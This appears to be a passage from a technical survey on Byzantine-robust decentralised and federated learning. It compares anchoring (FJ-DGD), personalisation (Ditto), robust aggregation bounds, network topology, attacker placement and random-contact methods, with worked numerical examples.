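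The reason this helps is unclear. An agent that overfits its training images usually becomes more accurate on them, so training accuracy is a poor indicator of overfitting. The rule may instead work by keeping a model from a round in which the noise happened to do little harm.

Early stopping slightly reduced accuracy under full collaboration, so the reported result for full collaboration does not use it. This is fair to the baseline, but part of the difference may come from the stopping rule. The rule could also affect an agent's neighbours, because an agent that has stopped training still sends them its parameters. If these no longer change, it acts like a stubborn agent, although one with a fairly good model.

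### Comparisons that are still missing

Ballotta and colleagues compared FJ-DGD only with full collaboration and isolation, not with any robust aggregation rule. They object that trimming requires many links and a shared limit on the number of attackers. In a network like theirs, however, an agent has about 15 neighbours on average, and only one or two are malicious. An agent with 15 neighbours could drop the three highest and three lowest values of each parameter and still have nine left. Agents near the corners of the square have far fewer neighbours, so trimming might not protect all of them. But noise this large should be easy to filter, and a rule such as BRIDGE or ClippedGossip could well have done better than anchoring.

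The tests also left out attackers that choose their messages to do the most harm. Zero-mean noise is among the weakest attacks described earlier. An attacker that always pushes in one direction, or hides within the normal spread of honest models, causes damage that does not cancel out. FJ-DGD-2 is particularly vulnerable to such attackers because its collaborative models have no protection.

Deep neural networks are another gap, because the mixing step may fail for them. Their losses are not convex, so the average of two good models can be a bad one, as in He and colleagues' two-group test on colour photographs. FJ-DGD-2 trains y and z separately for hundreds of rounds before an agent uses their average, so they could become incompatible in the same way. An agent could avoid this by averaging the two models' predictions instead of their parameters, but it would then have to run both models.

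All the experiments used the same λ for every agent. Ballotta and colleagues note that in practice agents may have to set their own, and they ask whether the method would still converge. Their first theorem already covers this case for FJ-DGD-2 without attackers, because it allows a different λ for each agent. A bad choice of λ can harm an agent's neighbours under FJ-DGD-1, where the agent sends the blended model, but not under FJ-DGD-2, where λ affects only the model the agent uses itself.

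How an agent should choose its λ is still an open question. Ballotta and colleagues suggest adapting it to how much the agent differs from its neighbours, or borrowing from the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which people listen only to opinions close to their own. Both ideas would have the same problem as distance-based filters, because an honest agent with unusual data also differs from its neighbours.

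A later paper, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study how malicious agents manipulate groups of AI agents built on large language models. It reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen model closely matches the behaviour of these groups in experiments, which supports the model as a description of how influence spreads. The paper does not test FJ-DGD, because it applies the model to opinions rather than to the training of shared parameters.

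### A stopgap until attackers are found

Ballotta and colleagues propose FJ-DGD as either a permanent or a temporary defence. In the temporary case, agents could use it from the first round while a slower method identifies the malicious agents, and then switch to a standard algorithm. The slower method could be ordinary network security or the trust values used in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*.

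Early protection helps less in training than in averaging, where early damage is permanent. In training with strongly convex losses, the damage fades once the agents cut off the attackers. With ζ = 0.9, less than 1% of it remains after 44 rounds. A stopgap is therefore most useful when agents must act on their models while still training, as robots or cars might. It may also matter for neural networks, where early damage could lead training towards a worse solution.

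At the switch, agents that have used FJ-DGD-2 still hold a damaged z. They could continue from it and wait for the damage to fade, or restart from y, which is unaffected by attackers but reflects only their own data. Agents whose data differ could also keep λ above 0 after the attackers are gone, because anchoring still gives them better local models.

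## How much collaboration is worth keeping

FJ-DGD gives agents an anchoring weight but no rule for choosing it. The most precise work on that choice comes from federated learning, where agents are called clients. This work assumes a trusted server that can reach every client, so its guarantees do not carry over directly to a network without one. But each client faces the same trade-off as an agent in a decentralised network. The collaboration level c is the weight that a client gives to the group's objective. A client with c = 0 trains alone and one with c = 1 collaborates fully, so c runs in the opposite direction to λ.

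### A private model tied to a shared one

In the method of Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, each client trains two models. One is the usual shared model, w. The other, v, is personal, and the client chooses it to

minimise (own loss at v) + (s/2)‖v − w‖².

The second term penalises distance from the shared model, with strength s. At s = 0 the client trains alone, and as s grows, v approaches w. If the loss is ½(v − θ)², the solution is (θ + sw)/(1 + s), so c = s/(1 + s).

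The server and the clients train the shared model w as usual in federated learning. In each round, a client also takes a few gradient steps on its personal model v, which never leaves the device. As in FJ-DGD-2, a false message can affect v only through w.

Li and colleagues expected this to make learning more robust. If all clients have the same kind of data and nobody attacks, w is the best model for everyone. Under attack, w may be corrupted, but a client that trains alone has too few samples. An intermediate s lets v move away from a corrupted w while still using some of what other clients have learned. Honest clients with unusual data also keep a model that fits their data, even if a robust rule filters their updates out of w.

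Like anchoring, the squared penalty does not cap an attacker's influence: whoever can move w without limit can do the same to v.

Li and colleagues also calculated the best s for estimating a mean. Each client has m observations with variance σ² around its own true value, and the true values vary between clients with variance τ². Without attackers, the best s is σ²/(mτ²), which gives

c = (σ²/m)/(σ²/m + τ²).

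The client should therefore rely more on the others if its own average is noisy, and less if the clients really differ. With σ = 15, m = 20 and τ = 2, c is 0.74.

Attackers barely change this result, because the model treats them as clients whose true values vary more widely. If 100 of 600 clients are malicious and their values have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2, the best c falls only to 0.73. The model assumes that the attackers do not collude, so their errors largely cancel.

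### Ditto under attack

The experiments covered harsher attacks, in which malicious clients trained on wrong labels, sent random parameters, or scaled up their updates to dominate the average. The table gives honest clients' mean local accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each of the 500 clients had pictures from five categories.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
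|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Wrong labels | 80% | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Random parameters | 80% | 85.7% | 87.9% | 91.3% |
| Scaled updates | 20% | 55.1% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| Scaled updates | 50% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

Ditto beat both training alone and training a single shared model, except under the heaviest attack, where clients did slightly better alone. Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about six percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust rule for training a single shared model.

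Li and colleagues assumed that the clients knew whether the attack was strong, which made it easier to choose s. Each client chose the value by testing the results on data it had set aside, trying 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 if the attack was strong and 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. Clients with very little set-aside data used a fixed value.

A poor choice of s could cancel the gain from collaborating. In a test on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, 20% of the clients sent scaled updates. Clients training alone reached 62.0% accuracy. Ditto reached 65.0% with the best fixed s, which nobody can find without knowing which clients are honest, but only 61.3% when clients chose s themselves.

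In 2020, Li and colleagues had already found that Ditto usually worked better with a robust rule at the server. Under that same attack on FEMNIST, accuracy was 6% with clipping alone, 65% with Ditto alone and 67% with both. With 10% malicious clients, clipping alone reached 79.5%, about ten points more than Ditto alone, and the combination was again the best at 81.3%. But when 80% of clients had wrong labels, adding clipping lowered Ditto's accuracy by about two points.

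Later work found that Ditto does not resist backdoor attacks, in which the model learns to give a label of the attacker's choice whenever an image contains a certain pattern, and behaves normally otherwise. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, ran 600 experiments with four such attacks and six personalisation methods. One malicious client took part in every tenth round and could only alter its own training images. Methods in which clients share the whole model, including Ditto, gave no protection. Personal models that depended more on the shared model were more vulnerable.

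A likely reason is that an honest client's images do not contain the pattern. The backdoor then does not raise the client's loss, so the client's data does not move v away from the attacker's behaviour. Testing several values of s on its own images would not reveal the backdoor either.

### How good a robust rule has to be

Ditto can use a robust rule, but its theory does not say how the quality of that rule should affect c. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, build both defences into one problem. Each honest client tries to

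minimise (1 − c) × (own loss) + c × (average loss of the honest clients).

The clients can't compute the second part, because none of them knows which clients are honest. They estimate it with a robust aggregation rule, and the best c depends on how far off that estimate may be.

Allouah and colleagues measure this with a property called (f, κ)-robustness. Suppose a rule receives n vectors, of which up to f may be false. It is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible input and every group of n − f vectors,

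(distance of the result from the group's mean)² ≤ κ × (mean squared distance of the group's members from that mean).

The condition covers every group because any of them could be the honest one. A small κ means the result stays close to the honest mean. If the honest vectors are all equal, the result must equal them exactly.

In the ten-agent example, the honest values have a mean squared distance of 1 from their mean, and trimming gives 0.19, a squared error of 0.035. A κ of 0.035 would be enough for this example. But κ has to hold for all inputs and cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for one attacker among ten agents.

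To see why, suppose that n − f clients report 0 and f report 1. The clients reporting 0 may be the honest ones, and since they agree exactly, the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could also be the f clients reporting 1 and n − 2f of those reporting 0. Their mean is f/(n − f), so the rule's squared error, divided by their mean squared distance from that mean, is f/(n − 2f). κ must be at least this large, and this lower limit grows without bound as f approaches half of n.

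Plain averaging is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ.

### The best level for estimating a mean

Suppose again that each client has m observations with variance σ² around its own true value. It computes the average of its observations, sends it to the others and estimates its true value as

(1 − c) × (own average) + c × (result of the robust rule).

With many honest clients, there are three sources of error:

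- The noise in the client's own average contributes (1 − c)²σ²/m.
- The client's true value differs from the honest clients' mean by a distance D, which contributes c²D².
- The robust rule may miss the mean of the honest averages. This contributes at most c²κ(σ²/m + Δ²), where Δ² is the mean squared distance of the honest clients' true values from their mean.

Call the sum of the three E(c). Allouah and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most 3E(c), where the factor of 3 allows for errors that point in the same direction. Setting the derivative of E(c) to zero gives

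c* = (σ²/m)/((1 + κ)σ²/m + D² + κΔ²).

The exact formula multiplies σ²/m by 1 − 1/(n − f), which is close to 1 in a large group. Without malicious clients, E(c) is the true error, and c* matches Ditto's formula if D² equals its average. With malicious clients, c* minimises only an upper bound on the error.

At a client's best collaboration level, c*, the sum E(c) is lower than in isolation by a fraction c*. A client with a c* of 0.6 can therefore expect to remove about 60% of the error it would have alone, while one with a c* of 0.01 gains almost nothing. At twice c*, a client does no better than alone, so full collaboration beats isolation only if c* is above 0.5.

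In their default case, Allouah and colleagues use 600 clients, 100 of them malicious, with 20 observations each. σ is 15, and the true values have a standard deviation σ_h of 2. σ²/m is then 11.25, and both D² and Δ² are about 4 on average, so

c* = 11.25/((1 + κ)(11.25 + 4)) ≈ 0.74/(1 + κ).

This is 0.61 for κ = 0.2 and 0.37 for κ = 1. For their own predictions, Allouah and colleagues set κ to f/(n − 2f), which is 0.25 here and gives 0.59. The table uses the same κ for other numbers of malicious clients. A client that works alone has an error of 11.25 in every row.

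| Malicious clients | κ | c* | E at c* | E with full collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 19.2 |

With 150 malicious clients, full collaboration is slightly worse than isolation, even with a robust rule, but reducing c to about 0.5 halves the error. The robust rule keeps the attackers' influence finite, and the lower c reduces the influence that remains. If the clients used plain averaging instead, κ would be infinite and c* would be 0, which matches the earlier result for anchoring against unlimited false reports.

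The best collaboration level also differs between clients. In the default case with κ = 0.25, a client whose true value equals the honest mean should use a level of 0.75, while one whose true value is 6 away should use 0.22.

### How cautious the formula is

The formula can set collaboration too low because κ covers the worst possible arrangement of honest values. Suppose 200 of 600 clients are malicious and the honest clients all have the same true value. The formula gives c* = 0.5. Now suppose the robust rule is the median and the honest averages follow a bell curve. If all 200 attackers report huge numbers, the median moves to the 75th percentile of the honest averages, which is 0.67 standard deviations too high. The median's squared error is then about 0.45 times that of a client working alone, and the best c is about 0.69.

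The simulations by Allouah and colleagues suggest the same. The true values were centred on 10, and malicious clients sent their values with the opposite sign. The robust rule replaced each value with the average of those closest to it (nearest-neighbour mixing), then took a trimmed mean. When the honest clients barely differed, the best level of collaboration was close to 1, while the formula gives 0.8 for identical clients.

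In the other simulations, the best level of collaboration changed as predicted. It fell as the clients became more different or as more of them were malicious. It rose with the noise in each client's observations, but never reached 1, however large the noise. With 150 malicious clients, the best level gave half the error of local estimation, close to the 49% reduction the formula implies. These results are averages over 20 runs with one simple attack. Reports near −10 are easy to tell from honest values near 10, so a shift hidden among the honest values would be a harder test.

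### From means to classifiers

Allouah and colleagues extend the analysis to two-class classifiers trained by gradient descent. In each round, a client sends its model to all the others, and each returns the gradient of its own loss at that model. The client combines these gradients with the robust rule, then takes a gradient step using (1 − c) × (its own gradient) + c × (the combined gradient).

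The theorem requires strongly convex losses and a limit, G², on the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average. After many rounds, a bound on the client's excess loss on its own distribution has three parts:

- The harm from malicious clients is proportional to c²κG², so halving c reduces it to a quarter.
- The harm from differing data is 2cΦ. Φ limits how much any model's loss can differ between the client's distribution and that of the honest clients together.
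- The sampling error is on the order of √(P/m) for a client that trains alone, and falls to about √(P/(m(n − f))) with full collaboration. P is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is.

Minimising a simplified version of the bound gives approximately

c* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ)/((f/n)G²),

with negative results raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows in which direction c should move but not which value to set. Suppose √(P/m) is 0.3, Φ is 0.1, G² is 1 and 40% of the clients are malicious. Then c* is 0.5. If every client has four times as much data, c* falls to about 0.13, and with sixteen times as much data it is 0.

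In mean estimation, c* could be small but never 0. The classifier formula can give c* = 0, meaning complete isolation, because the harm from differing data in its bound is proportional to c rather than c². The bound has to hold for the worst model, so a client at the threshold might still gain a little from collaborating.

When there are no attackers, the simplified formula's denominator is also 0, so it gives only isolation or full collaboration, whereas the formula for means gave 0.74 in the default case. The thresholds are therefore less reliable than the general direction.

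Allouah and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with 20 clients, using logistic regression to detect phishing websites and a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The theory does not cover the neural network. Three, six or nine of the clients were malicious and flipped the signs of their gradients. The robust rule was the same as in the simulations.

With nine malicious clients, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy on the clients' own test data, and reducing c raised accuracy a great deal. A robust rule can do least in this case, because the smallest possible κ is 4.5, compared with 0.75 for six malicious clients and 0.21 for three. On the digits, an intermediate c was best when clients had little data and three or six of them were malicious. The phishing test showed the same pattern with three malicious clients.

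### When a client does better alone

A client gains little from the others if its own task is easy, if honest clients differ a lot, or if many clients are malicious. In the default case for means, with 100 malicious clients, c* is 0.59. It falls to 0.01 if the observations are less noisy (σ = 1 instead of 15), to 0.08 if the true values vary five times as much (σ_h = 10), or to 0.37 if 200 clients are malicious. In this example, an easy task or large differences between honest clients reduce c* more than doubling the number of malicious clients does.

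When clients have more data, fewer attackers are enough to make full collaboration worse than learning alone. Without malicious clients, the formula predicts that full collaboration is better than isolation as long as each client has at most 56 observations. With 100 malicious clients, the limit is 33. Allouah and colleagues found the same effect in the phishing data. As clients received more samples, a smaller share of malicious clients was enough to make local learning better than full collaboration with a robust rule.

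All these results concern local accuracy. The formulas treat any difference between a client and the group as harmful, so they give a value of c that is too low for a client that will later meet the kinds of cases the others have seen.

A client also cannot calculate c* from what it knows. It can estimate σ from its own observations and guess f, but D and Δ depend on which of the other clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues choose c after comparing the results. It is more practical for a client to test several levels of collaboration on data it has set aside, as in Ditto, but this test is least accurate for clients with little data.

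Another approach is to vary c within the group. In *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), a client treats its own samples as verified, filters the samples from others, and sorts them into clusters. It can then rely heavily on similar clients and ignore the rest. The guarantee depends on a particular model of how clients differ and how attackers behave.

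### Sharing only part of the model

Lowering c weakens the group's influence on every parameter equally. Clients can also share some parameters fully and keep the others private. In a neural network, the early layers turn an image into a list of features, called a representation, and the last layer, called the head, turns the features into a label. The representation may suit all clients even if their labels or mix of cases differ.

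Keeping part of each model private worked against backdoors where Ditto did not. In 2023 tests by Qin and colleagues, FedRep, in which each client keeps its own head, reduced the attacks' success rate to below 10%. They argue that the private parts stop the backdoor from spreading between personal models. They also propose a simpler defence, in which clients train any shared model, then reset its last layer and retrain that layer on their own data.

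*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) adds a robust rule for combining gradients. In each round, every client fits its own head and sends a trusted server a gradient for the representation only, and the server applies the rule to these gradients. Honest clients with different data need different heads, but they can share a representation. Once their heads fit, their gradients for it differ mainly because of sampling noise and the representation's remaining error. This smaller disagreement makes malicious gradients harder to hide, and the bound no longer includes the error that differing data normally cause in robust rules.

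The guarantee holds only if one representation suits every honest client, training starts close to it, and the share of malicious clients is small. Toso and colleagues tested the method with 50 honest and five malicious clients per round. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 38 to 42 percentage points higher than that of a single shared model under the same robust rules. On FEMNIST, it was 19 to 22 points higher.

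The gain on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the value of the shared representation. Each client had images from only two of the ten classes, so its personal head just had to tell those two apart. In one setting the shared model reached 46%, which is about what a client would get by guessing between its own two classes. A comparison with clients that train alone would show how much the collaboration contributed.

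### Without a trusted server

The algorithm by Allouah and colleagues can run without a server, with each client acting as the server for its own model. But every client must then exchange messages with all the others and compute a gradient for each of their models. A round takes 380 gradients for 20 clients and about 359,000 for 600. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and use the algorithm mainly to study what is possible in principle.

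Decentralised methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly select each client's collaborators instead of adjusting how much it collaborates. In *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026), each client averages only with neighbours that pass a screening. If the screening is perfect, it also cuts links between honest clients with very different data, and the network splits into groups of compatible clients. This suits clients that need only local accuracy, but a client with rare data may have no neighbours left to average with.

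*Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) lets clients change collaborators during training by comparing gradients. It mentions robustness to malicious clients as a benefit, but its guarantees cover only differences between clients' data. *Communication-Constrained Private Decentralized Online Personalized Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that agents can learn their own means faster together than alone. The proof assumes an oracle tells them whose data are similar, but an attacker would try to fake that similarity.

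FJ-DGD is the decentralised method that comes closest to having an adjustable c, but it has no robust rule. In Xu and colleagues' theory, which has no attackers, groups of similar models form even if the agents in a group are only approximately interchangeable.

The formula for means gives a rough estimate of how much agents in a sparse network could gain from combining the two defences. Suppose an agent exchanges averages once with four neighbours, giving it five values including its own, with the same noise and differences as in the default case. If one neighbour is malicious, κ is at least 1/3, c* is at most 0.55, and collaborating removes about 41% of the agent's error. If two are malicious, κ is at least 2, c* is at most 0.25, and the gain falls to about 16%. This calculation doesn't account for repeated exchanges, in which even an honest neighbour's message may carry false values from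 farther away.

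## Whether fewer links and fewer messages contain the damage

With anchoring, an agent keeps all its neighbours but gives each less weight. It can also collaborate less by cutting links permanently, contacting only a few agents in each round, or exchanging messages less often. These three methods keep out some false messages, but they also keep out honest ones, which would have diluted the false ones.

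### What a link carries

A calculation with the anchoring rule shows both effects. Suppose one malicious agent reports 3 in every round and the honest agents use λ = 0.1. The honest agents' observations are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The agents are either all linked to one another or arranged in a ring, where each has two neighbours. The error below is the honest agents' expected total squared distance from their true mean.

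| Network | Attacker's weight with its neighbours | Attacker's weight in the honest mean | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, ring | 0.64 | 0.36 | 13.4 |
| 10 agents, all linked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20.6 |
| 100 agents, ring | 0.63 | 0.03 | 22.3 |
| 100 agents, all linked | 0.08 | 0.08 | 7.2 |

With ten agents, the ring contains the damage better than the fully linked network. In the full network, the attacker reaches all nine honest agents directly. In the ring, the attacker's value weakens at every step because each agent mixes in its own observation.

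With 100 agents the order reverses, and the ring has a larger error than the fully linked network. The attacker still has less weight on average in the ring, but its two neighbours are badly misled, and the other agents can average over only a few nearby observations. This lack of honest information accounts for 10.6 of the ring's error of 22.3, compared with 1.0 in the fully linked network. Even with the best λ for each network, the error is about 22 in the ring and 5 in the fully linked network.

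### Denser networks usually suffer less

Ballotta and colleagues studied this numerically in 2024 with random networks of 100 agents, keeping λ at 0.1. They used three families:

- In regular networks, every agent has the same number of links.
- In Erdős–Rényi networks, each pair of agents is linked with the same probability.
- In random geometric networks, agents have random positions in a square and are linked if they are close enough.

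The experiments used either one attacker, placed where it did the most harm, or five misbehaving agents, placed at random. Each setting's results are averages over at least 1,000 networks.

More links reduced the error on average in all three families of networks, with one exception. In geometric networks, raising the linking distance from 0.35 to 0.5 increased the error caused by an attacker placed where it does the most damage. Ballotta and colleagues suggest that dense areas form and that an attacker inside one can reach much of the network quickly. The exception disappeared when they placed the misbehaving agents at random.

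Uneven numbers of links also seemed to increase the damage. When the attacker was in the worst position, errors were smallest in regular networks and largest in Erdős–Rényi networks, which contain both hubs and nearly isolated agents. Part of the reason may be that each agent gave all its neighbours equal weights. If an attacker is linked to twenty agents that each have two neighbours, it gets half of each agent's neighbour weight, for a total of 10. In a regular network, an attacker's weights always add up to 1. The Metropolis rule lowers the weight on every link to a hub, which would keep the total below 1, so these results may overstate the harm that uneven links cause under that rule.

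In a separate test, Ballotta and colleagues removed links one at a time from a network of 50 agents with four links each. Each time, they chose the link whose removal did the least harm when the attacker was placed where it could do the most damage, and no agent lost more than one link. The error still rose almost steadily as they removed links, at both λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.7.

At λ = 0.7, a network where every agent had exactly three links did better than one where nearly all had three and the rest had four. So a few extra links can do harm if they make the network uneven. But at λ = 0.2, an evenly thinned network could do worse than uneven ones, because Ballotta and colleagues had removed its links without regard to the error. All of these are numerical observations about attackers that don't adapt, and they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

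### Where malicious agents do the most harm

Most tests of defences place malicious agents at random or in a position chosen for convenience. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that this can make a defence look stronger than it is. They score a set of malicious agents by its influence over T rounds of plain averaging:

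Φ = (1/R) × Σ (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ, summed over rounds t = 1 to T, honest agents i and malicious agents j.

R is the number of honest agents, and (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent j's value has in agent i's value t rounds later. On the line of three agents from the first section, an attacker in the middle scores 0.67 over two rounds and an attacker at one end scores 0.39. In the long run, each of the three has a weight of 1/3 in every agent's value. So under doubly stochastic weights, a good position mainly makes an attacker's influence spread sooner. An attacker can search for a high-scoring set of agents without training any model, by adding agents one at a time and then trying swaps.

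Gabrielli and Tolomei tested such placements on 50 agents that learned to recognise handwritten digits for 30 rounds with plain averaging. Five agents were malicious and trained a backdoor into their models. Each network averaged between four and five links per agent. The table gives the share of marked images that honest agents' models misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Network | Random placement | Agents with the most links | Placement with a high Φ |
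|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tightly linked groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Scale-free (a few large hubs) | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Random geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

Choosing the malicious agents' positions well about tripled the attack's success where a few agents had far more links than the rest, but added only about five points in the evenly linked ring of groups. This fits the finding that spreading links evenly protects against a worst-placed attacker. However, the ring of groups was also the most exposed of these four networks when the malicious agents were placed at random. In the geometric network, choosing the agents with the most links worked badly for the attacker, probably because those agents sit close together and mislead the same neighbours. The averages come from five runs and are uncertain by up to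 about ten points.

A robust rule did not remove the advantage attackers gain from better positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, the distance-based filter that did well in the 150-agent comparison described earlier, on two 20-agent networks from its original evaluation, each with four malicious agents. With the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. Moving them to better positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. In some cases, the backdoor succeeded more often with BALANCE than with plain averaging.

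The attacker in these tests knows every link and can take over any agent it chooses, and the network never changes. If agents changed partners every round, a well-placed agent would soon lose its value to the attacker.

### Contacting a few random agents

Changing partners is the idea behind RPEL (Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning), which El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, designed for networks in which any agent can contact any other. In each round, an honest agent does the following:

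1. It takes a gradient step on its own data.
2. It picks s other agents at random and requests their models.
3. It combines these models with its own using a robust aggregation rule.

Agents request models instead of sending them out. If senders chose the recipients, malicious agents could send false models to everyone in every round.

Contacting fewer agents doesn't lower the average share of malicious models that an agent receives, but it makes that share vary more. Suppose three of 20 agents are malicious and each agent contacts s = 6 others per round. An honest agent then contacts no malicious agents in about 30% of rounds, but it contacts all three in about 2%. In those rounds, three of the seven models it combines are malicious, compared with three of 20 if everyone exchanged models. The robust rule has to withstand the worst sample that any honest agent draws in any round of training.

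The guarantee holds with high probability because a very bad sample becomes exponentially less likely as s grows. El Mrini and colleagues bound the probability for one sample and sum that bound over all honest agents and rounds. Ten times as many agents make the sum ten times as large, but adding a fixed amount to s can offset this. The required s therefore grows with the logarithm of n, and the number of messages per round grows as n log n instead of n².

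The proven formula is conservative. For 100,000 agents, 10% of them malicious, and 200 rounds, it requires about 635 contacts per round for 95% certainty. In simulations of the sampling alone, 30 contacts were enough to give all 90,000 honest agents an honest majority in every round. Thirty is close to the minimum, since there is still about a 6% chance that at least one of these 18 million samples has a malicious majority.

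The convergence proof, however, requires more than an honest majority. It needs a robust rule with κ below 1/6. Since κ can't be smaller than f/(n − 2f), fewer than one in eight of the models that an agent combines may be malicious. In the main experiments, 37% to 44% of the models in the worst samples were malicious, so the results below show that the method can work in conditions the proof doesn't cover.

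With three malicious agents out of 20 and fairly similar data, RPEL reached close to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks when each agent contacted six others. Contacting all 19 others gave about the same accuracy but took more than three times as many messages. El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with CS₊ and ClippedGossip on fixed random networks that carried the same number of messages. RPEL was more accurate, especially when there were few messages, and its worst-performing honest agent did consistently better. These experiments used only two or three random seeds.

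Agents that can reach only their neighbours, such as robots with short-range radios, can't use RPEL. El Mrini and colleagues note that fixed-network methods suit those cases better. RPEL also assumes that every agent answers promptly, so malicious agents could slow the training by delaying their replies.

### Dropping suspicious links at random

When the network is fixed, agents can still ignore some links in some rounds. Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, let the probability depend on how different the two agents look. Their method, GT-PD, uses gradient tracking, so each agent sends its parameters x and its running estimate y of the average gradient. The score of the link between agents i and j starts with

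‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / (½(‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖²) + η²),

where η is a constant that prevents division by zero. The same expression for y is added to it. Each part is at most 4, so the score S is at most 8. The agents keep the link with certainty if S is no higher than a tolerance S₀, and otherwise with probability e^(−a(S − S₀)), where a sets how strict the rule is.

With a = 1 and S₀ = 1, a neighbour that sends the negative of the receiving agent's own parameters scores almost 4 on the first part of the score alone, so the link is kept in only about 5% of rounds. A hidden shift barely changes the score, so the link stays. As under any distance test, an honest agent with unusual data can also lose its link, but the probability of keeping the link never reaches zero, so its messages still occasionally get through.

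When two honest agents drop their link, they always do so in the same round, and each moves the freed weight to its own value. Dropping links therefore doesn't shift the honest mean, whereas trimming can. The agents also clip every message they accept to a fixed radius τ.

Dezhboro and colleagues prove two convergence results for honest agents whose average loss is strongly convex. In one, the agents drop every link to a malicious agent in every round, and they converge at a geometric rate to a small region around the best shared model. The region's size depends on the sampling noise in the gradients and gets smaller as the step size does. This case is an idealised benchmark, because the scoring rule never drops a link with certainty.

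If some false messages get through, their errors accumulate in the running estimate y, which is the weakness of gradient tracking described earlier. A variant called GT-PD-L discards a fixed share of y in every round so that old errors fade. The honest agents then converge to a bounded region, provided the step size and the malicious neighbours' total weight δ are small enough and clipping leaves honest messages unchanged.

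The bound on this region has a term proportional to (δτ/α)², so the bound grows as the step size α shrinks. It also uses the full value of δ, as if the agents never dropped a link to an attacker. The theorem therefore shows the effect of clipping and forgetting, but not how much dropping links adds. On handwritten digits, GT-PD-L with all three mechanisms was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than a trimmed mean under stealthy attacks.

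Dropping links at random limits the damage much less than dropping links to suspected agents. Dezhboro and colleagues show that if agents keep each link with the same probability p, they give their neighbours p times the usual weight in expectation. The spectral gap, which governs how fast honest agents agree, shrinks by the same factor. In pure averaging, dropping links this way only delays a stubborn attacker.

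### Communicating less often

Agents can also exchange models in only some rounds and train alone in between. El Mrini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with attackers present, using three local steps before each exchange instead of one. Accuracy rose above 75% much faster. But the agents did three times as much training per exchange, so the test doesn't show whether the attackers had less influence.

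To isolate the effect, the number of gradient steps has to stay the same. In the ten-agent example with losses ½(x − θ)², a step size of 0.1 and an attacker that always reports 3, the agents eventually settle into a cycle in which the honest agents move towards the attacker at each exchange and back towards their own data afterwards. The ranges below therefore cover one cycle.

| Exchange | Honest mean | Total squared error |
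|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1.58 | 22.5 |
| At every third step | 0.75 to 0.92 | 5.5 to 7.7 |
| At every tenth step | 0.19 to 0.48 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Never | 0 | 9 |

In this example, rare exchanges work like an anchor. They do about as well as FJ-DGD-1 at its best λ, without a second model. They also have the same weakness. If agents exchange at every tenth step and the attacker reports 300, the honest mean would still move to 48 right after an exchange. Pure averaging has no local training to pull the agents back, so exchanging less often only delays when they reach the attacker's value.

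Without an attacker, long gaps between messages reduce accuracy because each agent drifts towards the model that fits its own small sample. Averaging may also work less well for neural networks that have trained apart for too long.

### Whether a server would be safer

Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that in federated learning, a false update that the server fails to filter reaches every client within one round, whichever client sent it. In a sparse decentralised network, the update needs several rounds to reach distant agents. This delay helps if agents use it to find the attacker, or if a backdoor fades within a few links.

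A trusted server helps because it receives all the messages at once and a malicious client can't send different values to different clients. The limit of one third malicious nodes that Gaucher and colleagues found for fully linked networks depends on attackers being able to do that. With a server, a robust rule can bound the error as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

Random contacts narrow this difference. In RPEL, the error that remains because honest agents have different data is on the order of (b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) times their heterogeneity, where s is the number of contacts and b̂ is the largest number of malicious agents in any sample. El Mrini and colleagues show that, with enough contacts, this error grows in the same way as the unavoidable error with a server, which is on the order of the malicious share. The constants can still differ a lot. In the 20-agent test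 with six contacts, (b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) is 4/7, almost four times the malicious share of 3/20.

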